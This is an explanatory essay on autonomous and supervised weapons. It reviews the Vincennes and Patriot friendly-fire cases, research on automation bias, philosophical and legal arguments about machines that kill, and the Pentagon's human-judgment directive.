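Armed forces accepted these modes because people may be too slow to approve every shot. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears over the horizon 20 kilometres away will hit the ship in 67 seconds. If several arrive together, there is even less time to deal with each. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the flight time of Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missile at "a matter of seconds". Hesitation had already led to deaths in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back.

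The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows supervised weapons to select and engage targets to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, but it does not allow them to select people as targets. Crews also set their own limits. On the day USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

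Rules written in advance work best against objects that behave like nothing else in the area, such as a missile flying just above the waves. An aircraft climbing through medium altitude may be a fighter or an airliner, and a computer cannot tell which from the flight path alone.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key, so Aegis did not fire automatically. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which had recorded what Aegis measured and which buttons many of the operators pressed.

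| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | A new track with a civilian code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, climbing, civilian code only | An operator reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, climbing | Rogers told his superiors he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
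| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers held fire, and the warnings continued |
| 10:23 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 feet, climbing | An operator began to report that it was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | The ship launched two missiles |

The crew had some reason for suspicion. The Vincennes had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats since 10:13. Bandar Abbas was a military airfield as well as a civilian one, Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. The flight had also left 27 minutes late, which made the airline timetable in the ship's control room less useful.

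The F-14 report came from a misused instrument. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, a system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The operator saw a kind of code that only military aircraft use. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but he had to move the area his equipment was querying by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals farther than normal, so he probably picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded a military code from the airliner, but another operator labelled it an F-14 on the large screen.

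The altitude error is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported a descent had a readout in front of him showing a climb. Fogarty thought he might have confused height with distance, which was decreasing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. One supervisor was sure he had seen a height of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the airliner was at that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck it.

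Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, which showed each object's position, course and speed but not its current height. That appeared only on smaller console readouts. Rogers's own screen was set to the gunboats, and he relied on an air-warfare officer who had a readout directly in front of him. That officer passed on the report of a descent without checking it, and later told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

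Everyone in the room was overloaded. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the Vincennes turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that operators had to switch to another. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, said Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

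The rules also favoured firing. After the attack on the Stark, the Pentagon told its commanders they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". The ship had broadcast nine radio warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they meant. In one of them the Vincennes claimed to be in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American diplomatic history association, places the ship in Iranian waters.

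Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recognised the aircraft as a regular flight that carried pilgrims. They remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not recall it. The captain of the Sides correctly decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course and because it was sending out no radar signals. The inquiry's timeline does not show that his judgement reached Rogers, although Rogers had by then received tactical command of the Sides.

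The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. Crist thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted this, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked the ship. All three defended Rogers's decision, and they were judging their own service. The Pentagon's first public account had also repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had described a fast, diving aircraft outside the civilian air corridor. The tapes, which are the best evidence, support Fogarty's account of what the combat system had recorded.

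The evidence does not establish that a fully automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected this output. But Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It recorded a climb and a civilian code, which people then had to interpret, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes too. If the crew had set Aegis to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles, it would have killed the passengers sooner than Rogers did, because he waited.

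### Patriot's mistakes in Iraq

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, received no answer and fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

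The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and the lack of a transponder reply. The classification criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have, and a Tornado starting its descent met those criteria. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

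According to the ministry, the army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

FlightGlobal attributed the misclassification to the battery's "autonomous mode". In the ministry's summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was operating without its normal links to headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves. The two accounts also differ on the operators, whom FlightGlobal called newly trained and the ministry called fully trained.

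In April another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined both cases. Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the second must have been White's F/A-18. The board's public summary does not state whether an operator approved that shot, and its full report is classified. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

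Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles, the targets it was there to stop. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them killed anyone in the coalition or caused any damage. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, and judged the missile defence a substantial success.

Patriot's error rate looks tiny as a share of flights but alarming as a share of targets. It shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But those two aircraft were nearly one in five of the eleven targets in the board's account, and the other nine were missiles. This is the same base-rate problem as in nuclear warning, since there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

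The board described Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic" and thought this suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, but that alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already had the final decision and had almost no information that the computer lacked.

### Who was right, the machine or the person?

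| Case | The machine's output | The human judgement | Which was right | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles on their way | False alarm | Human | 0 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A diving F-14 | Machine, on height and code | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The crew agreed | Neither | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Not public | Not the machine | 1 |
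| Nine Iraqi missiles, 2003 | Ballistic missiles | The crews let Patriot engage | Both | 0 |

These cases do not support a general preference for human judgment over the machine's. By far the most deaths occurred where the machine's main data were right. Like the record of false missile warnings, the table is not a representative sample, because inquiries follow disasters. It also simplifies the Vincennes case, in which one instrument helped to mislead the crew while another displayed the correct information.

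### Automation bias and distrust of good advice

Psychologists call the Patriot crew's kind of mistake *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person either to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject sound advice from a machine in favour of one's own judgement.

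Kahn and her co-authors present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but the term fits only loosely, because the air-warfare officer never looked at his readout, rather than looking at it and distrusting it. The Tornado case is not purely one of automation bias either, because the Patriot crew did what the army had trained them to do.

Laboratory work on the problem began in the 1990s. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted it. In a later review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so a better machine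 can make its supervisor worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries (the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia). People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, trusting it too much, and those who knew most were better calibrated. Few participants were close to expert, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

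The 2026 study repeated this experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. These people came from all nine countries, not only the United States. Each participant went through the following steps:

1. They learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail, and practised five times with feedback.
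2. They then classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.
3. After most answers they received a recommendation, which came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice itself was right or wrong at random.
4. They could keep their first answer or change it.

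The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, adjusted for background (95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) |
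| Rounds counted as rejecting correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The second row is higher than the first because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than the public's. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. Among the young members of the public, the two rates were almost the same.

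The third row is much less informative. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with correct advice. The study appears to count these people as averse, even though they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias therefore deserves little weight.

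People in these two groups changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so the experiment may largely have measured how readily they took advice from anyone, rather than a bias specific to machines.

The comparison has other limits. The cadets took part three years after the public, by which time AI tools had become much more common. Twenty-eight per cent of the cadets were women, compared with 57 per cent of the public sample. The cadets volunteered and received a small course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The design could not detect errors of omission. The gap may come from West Point's training or from the kind of student it admits. The study gives moderate evidence that some future officers resist bad advice better than their civilian peers when they have the relevant information in front of them, which officers in combat often do not.

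### What supervision needs in order to change outcomes

Supervisors need time, but time helps only if it brings better information. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was about to correct its error. Rogers waited while the airliner closed from 20 miles to 10, and his information got worse. A person with a veto can do very little against a missile that arrives within seconds. In that case, the important human decision comes earlier, when someone sets the rules and hours under which the weapon may fire by itself.

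Supervisors also need information from a source other than the output they are reviewing. Fogarty considered visual identification by a pilot the only certain way to tell an airliner from an attacker, but the United States had too few aircraft in the Gulf to provide it continuously. He also recommended giving officers the option of showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. After the Tornado's loss, the RAF's commander recommended testing every aircraft's transponder again after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

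Training should include cases in which the right action is not to fire. Fogarty proposed live missile exercises in which some of the target drones would fly like airliners. The Patriot crew had never had enough practice of this kind. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests also planting machine errors in exercises, because operators of a very reliable system will otherwise see too few errors to stay alert. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators. That might screen out some people who cope badly with stress, but it would not reduce the stress.

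Workload was one of the easier problems to fix on the Vincennes. Fogarty recommended relieving the air-warfare officer of radio reports, and Crowe wanted the vital data on one display. Workload pressure has since grown in other kinds of targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit that used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The unit needed twenty people where the old cell had needed more than two thousand, which is far more efficient but leaves far fewer people to notice an error.

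Finally, operators need permission to refuse. An officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The doubt changed nothing, because the rules treated an unidentified aircraft as a threat until someone proved otherwise. Commanders can reverse that presumption in airspace full of civilians and promise not to punish an officer who holds fire for good reason. The risk is that one of those officers may hold fire against a real attacker and lose a ship.

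## The moral and legal arguments over machines that choose whom to kill

Since about 2004, philosophers, lawyers and roboticists have argued over whether machines should choose whom to kill, even if they did it well. That year the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine that learns from its surroundings does harm that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Most of the main texts appeared over the next dozen years and discuss weapons that did not yet exist. Their predictions about software are now more dated than their moral arguments.

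### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law does not forbid killing in war, but it limits whom an attacker may target and how. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, sets out three main duties:

- *Distinction*: attackers may target fighters and military objects, but not civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They must also spare soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action.
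- *Proportionality*: attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions*: attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Distinction requires a lot of judgement, as the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) showed in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He used guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which sets three tests for when civilians make themselves lawful targets. Their act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm must follow in one causal step from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be designed to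 help one side at the other's expense, which excludes self-defence against unlawful violence. Anyone applying these tests has to understand tactics, causes and intentions.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, wrote in his 2013 report that a robot would struggle to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. But he also wrote that a soldier who meets a stranger and fears for his life may shoot at once, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger shoots first.

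Better sensors and software could overturn Heyns's doubts about distinction. They would help less with proportionality, because even if a sensor can count the people in a building, the law gives no formula for weighing their lives against military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plan, so a bridge that matters on the morning of an offensive may have no military value by the evening. Reasonable commanders can also disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

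### Arkin's case for law-abiding machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. Its designers can leave out fear and anger, and can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the distortion of evidence to fit expectations, which may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. Robots could also combine information from more sensors than people can, and do so faster. A robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

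Arkin supported his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked non-combatants or damaged their property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

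The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall short of the law's standards. But it measured attitudes and mistreatment, not unlawful killings, and it cannot show how a robot would have behaved under the same conditions.

Arkin's argument also applies better to killings done in anger than to killings ordered as policy. His list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge, but also genocidal thinking, profit and the belief that such killings help to win wars. A robot without anger would not take revenge, but a government that wanted a massacre could still order robots to carry one out, and they might do so more reliably than soldiers, some of whom would refuse.

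To show how a weapon might obey the law, Arkin's laboratory designed an *ethical governor*, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. This program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. In simulations, a drone could fire only if the attack met these conditions:

1. The mission allowed lethal force, there was a military need for it, and someone had accepted responsibility.
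2. The sensors had identified the target with more certainty than a threshold set before the mission.
3. The attack broke none of the prohibitions in the program's memory, such as those on striking hospitals or cultural sites.
4. At least one rule of engagement required an attack. If the law merely permitted one, the drone did not fire.
5. A search through the available weapons and release points found a combination whose expected civilian harm was acceptable for a target of that importance.

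If a condition failed, the governor blocked the attack and reported why. In one simulation the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor did not let it fire because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

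The governor handled proportionality with a table. The designers rated a target's military importance from 1 to 5 and civilian harm from none to high, then marked which combinations were acceptable. The drone was allowed to cause no civilian harm when attacking a level 1 target, a little for level 2, and a lot for level 5. The numbers were hypothetical, and real officers could choose stricter ones. But the designers had already decided whether the convoy was worth the lives of the people in the taxi when they filled in the table, so the program did not make that judgment. They also assumed that the sensors could identify targets accurately, which the Patriot batteries failed to do in 2003.

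A defender of this design could fairly reply that a written table applies the same standard every time and leaves a record, which many commanders do not do. This suggests that people must judge proportionality but can sometimes do so before the attack. The longer the weapon then operates, and the more the situation changes, the less their judgement will fit the actual circumstances.

### Who answers for a robot's war crime

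Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used this case to ask whom a court should try. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army may not use a weapon if, as a rule, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
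2. The programmers cannot answer for a truly autonomous weapon. They may have warned the army of its limits, and a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander cannot answer for it either. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, but an autonomous weapon picks its own target, and the officer's orders do not determine which.
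4. The machine cannot answer for itself. Responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires someone who can suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore answer for these deaths, and armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defended the opening premise by arguing that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that courts cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify a criminal. He did not apply the argument to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to artillery. He accepted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but he expected armies to drop that requirement because of the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links.

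He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015) used the same comparison to argue against him in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. When the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is likewise responsible if the learner crashes. A commander who releases a weapon without being able to predict what it will do is negligent, and the unpredictability adds to the commander's blame.

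This reply works well when the commander was reckless. It is harder to apply when the officer had every reason to trust the weapon. Suppose the weapon had passed thousands of realistic tests before it killed the surrendering soldiers. It would be wrong to call the officer negligent. A government could have a senior officer agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, but Sparrow would object that this punishes someone for an act they did not control. Simpson and Müller accept that in some cases nobody will deserve blame, and argue that this can be tolerable.

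### How much risk civilians may have to bear

Engineers build bridges to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that is reasonable given the costs and dangers, not to survive every possible flood. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, the deaths are tragic, but nobody is to blame.

Simpson and Müller apply this to weapons. Governments would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was made for. Anyone who failed in their duty would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty and the weapon still attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, perhaps nobody would be to blame.

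An obvious objection is that the country with the robots protects its own soldiers by shifting risk onto foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. A government can reduce the risk in different ways.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
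|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the benefit of the rest. Simpson and Müller think a good weapon would resemble policy G. Soldiers who stay at home would face no risk, and foreign civilians would face less than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, but robots cannot provide it because they remove one side's soldiers from danger altogether.

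They therefore require that civilians face less risk from a force with robots than from an all-human one, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. These conditions take account of each civilian's own interests rather than just adding up lives, and governments can test whether a force meets them.

But the comparison assumes that the same war would happen either way. In his United Nations report, Heyns warned that a government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, so the total number of deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

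Asaro pointed out that if software could identify civilians better than soldiers can, armies could use it to advise soldiers instead of replacing them. If soldiers using this software killed fewer civilians than a robot acting alone, Simpson and Müller's second condition would rule out the robot. But the robot might kill fewer, because people sometimes override correct information, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

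### Dignity and the duty not to delegate

Asaro's main argument is that, however well a machine performs, the law of war requires a person to consider the life at stake before each use of lethal force. Commanders, he says, may pass this duty to a subordinate, who is also responsible, but not to a machine. He compares killing in war with a trial, where software that reached more accurate verdicts than judges would still deprive defendants of the right to have a person consider their case and question whether the rule fits it.

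He did not think a person pressing a button was enough unless that person had the time, training and information to decide properly and was accountable for the decision.

The comparison with a trial is strained, because soldiers do not give their enemies a hearing, and the law lets an officer shell a trench without considering each man in it. Asaro is right that the law of war assumes human fighters, but the governments that wrote it had no other kind to consider. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro quotes, wrote that the argument ends in a principle that "one either accepts or does not".

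The duty Asaro proposes could also lead to more civilian deaths, because it would require human review even if review made a weapon's decisions worse. A civilian who had to choose beforehand might reasonably prefer the safer weapon, even without human review. Asaro would have to answer that people should make some decisions themselves, whatever the results.

Heyns gave a similar reason in 2013, when he asked the UN Human Rights Council for a moratorium. He wrote that machines should not have power over human life and death because they "lack morality and mortality", as quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). He also argued that "death by algorithm" violates people's dignity by treating them as pests or objects.

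Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing in a personal capacity on the ICRC's law and policy blog, replied that this argument depends on what dignity means. If it means the value people have because they can direct their own lives, as writers influenced by Kant suggest, then every weapon that kills them destroys it, and a rifle is as bad as an autonomous weapon in this respect. If it means humanity's high rank among beings, then being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but so would being killed by a virus, which seems absurd. Pop advised both sides to stop using the word until they could agree on its meaning.

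A defender of Heyns could reply that the killing is wrong less because of what happens to the victim than because nobody decided that this particular person should die. Sparrow later made a related argument that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) answers that the weapons armies already accept are no different. Long-range artillery supports that answer, since its crews rarely know whom they are killing.

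One remaining difference is that an officer who shells a trench has chosen the trench, whereas a weapon that searches a town for people who match a profile selects its victims by their appearance or behaviour. This supports a narrower objection, which applies to weapons that select people and has much less force against a ship's gun that fires at missiles.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two further claims, which *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises and disputes. They argued that nobody can turn moral reasoning into a complete set of rules, so a program that follows rules will sometimes go wrong. They also argued that even a machine that always did the right thing could not do it for the right reasons. They compared such a machine to a soldier who obeys every law of war but joined the army because he longs to kill people of a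 certain ethnic group. Most people would not want to send him to war.

The comparison is uncomfortable but imperfect. People object to the racist soldier because he acts out of a vile hatred, which a machine doesn't have, and perhaps because they expect him to break the rules one day.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that such arguments rest on an incoherent idea of these weapons. If a weapon only applies instructions, the reasons for the killing belong to the people who wrote the instructions and gave the order, and those reasons may be good. If it really decides for itself, it is no longer obvious that it cannot have reasons of its own. Purves and his co-authors also claimed only that the lack of right reasons counts against using the weapon, and saving enough lives could outweigh that objection.

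Their claim about rules is more practical, because a real case can test it.

### The girl who scouted for the Taliban

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes such a case in his book *Army of None* (2018). He was with a small team on a mountainside in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked slowly around them with some goats. She was reporting their position by radio, and fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the soldiers later discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thought killing her would have been wrong, although the law might have allowed it.

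The three Red Cross tests suggest why, because her report was likely to harm the soldiers, was part of a coordinated attack, and was meant to help one side against the other. None of the tests mentions age. Even when an act meets all three, the force used in response must still comply with the rest of the law under the guidance.

The soldiers spared her. Whether a law-following machine would have done the same depends on what it does by default. A program that attacked every lawful target would have fired. Arkin's ethical governor would not have, unless a rule of engagement required attacks on enemy scouts. A machine's designers could also prohibit it from shooting children, although its sensors might misjudge a person's age from a distance.

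Sparing the girl might even have been easier with a robot in the soldiers' place. The main reason to shoot her was that her report put the soldiers' lives in danger, and a commander can accept losing a robot. Other soldiers, such as some of those in the Iraq survey, might not have spared her.

The changed rule would not solve the general problem. Scharre's team needed no instruction about girls with goats, but the programmer has to hear of such a case or imagine it to write a rule for it. The next scout may be a boy of 15, or a child may be about to set off a bomb in a crowd, in which case an absolute ban on shooting children would lead to more deaths. Holding fire by default would deal with many unforeseen cases, but an enemy could exploit it by sending more children to scout. Software trained on many examples of human judgement might work better than a list of rules, but it would be harder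 to predict.

Purves and his co-authors may therefore be right that no list of rules is complete, but it does not follow that a machine would make worse decisions than soldiers overall.

### New rules or existing law

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as "systems which select and apply force to targets without human intervention", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' campaign briefing *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*. The definition covers such systems whether or not they use AI.

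Since 2021 the Red Cross has urged governments to adopt new binding rules that ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the scale of force. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians, and people would have to be able to intervene and switch them off. A ship's defence against missiles could meet these conditions. Stop Killer Robots also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it considers them dehumanising.

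Others think existing law is enough. It already forbids using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires states to review the legality of every new weapon. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman argued that a ban would be unworkable, because autonomy would arrive in small steps, and ethically questionable, because some of these weapons might be more precise. They preferred to develop international norms. Asaro replied that no technology is inevitable. He noted that the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs have not ended their use but have made these weapons harder to sell and more costly to use.

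The choice depends on what is wrong with these weapons. If the problem is that they kill the wrong people, governments could do much to address it by enforcing existing law, although each state reviews its own weapons. But the three duties mainly govern how attackers choose targets and limit harm, and do not expressly require a person to approve each attack. Asaro finds that requirement implicit in them, but his opponents do not. Governments that want the requirement would be wise to state it explicitly in law.

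### If machines made fewer wrongful killings than people

Imagine that autonomous weapons reliably caused fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers in the same situations. Some objections would disappear, while others would hardly change.

| Objection | Would it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell civilians from fighters | No |
| Machines cannot judge proportionality | Not as a prediction of worse results, but people would still have to decide what counts as excessive |
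| Nobody can answer for the deaths | Yes, but for fewer deaths |
| Robots make wars easier to start | Yes |
| A machine's decision to kill violates human dignity | Yes |
| A machine cannot act for the right reasons | Yes, but the lives saved could outweigh it |

If the objections about performance were the only sound ones, machines should be denied this authority only until they improved. Heyns suggested in his United Nations report that there might even be a duty to use better machines, comparing this to the argument that armies that have precise bombs should use them. A permanent refusal needs an objection that would still hold after machines improved and is strong enough to justify the extra deaths from not using them.

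None of the surviving objections clearly does this for every weapon. Commanders and governments can answer for most of the deaths. The worry that autonomous weapons make war easier is serious, but it also applies to drones that people fly from another continent. The argument from dignity is the strongest, and it gives a good reason not to let machines select people as targets. But it rests on a principle that informed people reject, and it does not explain why a machine should not shoot down a missile.

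It would be hard to prove that robots wrongfully kill fewer people than soldiers do. Armies seldom fully count their wrongful killings, and an enemy would look for ways to deceive the software. A low average error rate could also hide the risk of a rare disaster, since robots running the same program could all misread a surrender in the same way before anyone noticed.

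## National policies and treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so what armed forces may do with them depends on the general law of war and each government's own policy. The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's, which the White House ordered it to revise in 2026. That same year, one of the military's AI suppliers went to court after refusing to drop its own limits on such weapons, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding treaty at United Nations talks in Geneva.

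### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised edition in January 2023. The central rule of both editions is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Neither edition defines "appropriate". American officials have said they chose a flexible word because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. They have also said that judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. By this standard, a captain who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic for an hour in an empty stretch of sea has exercised judgement, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

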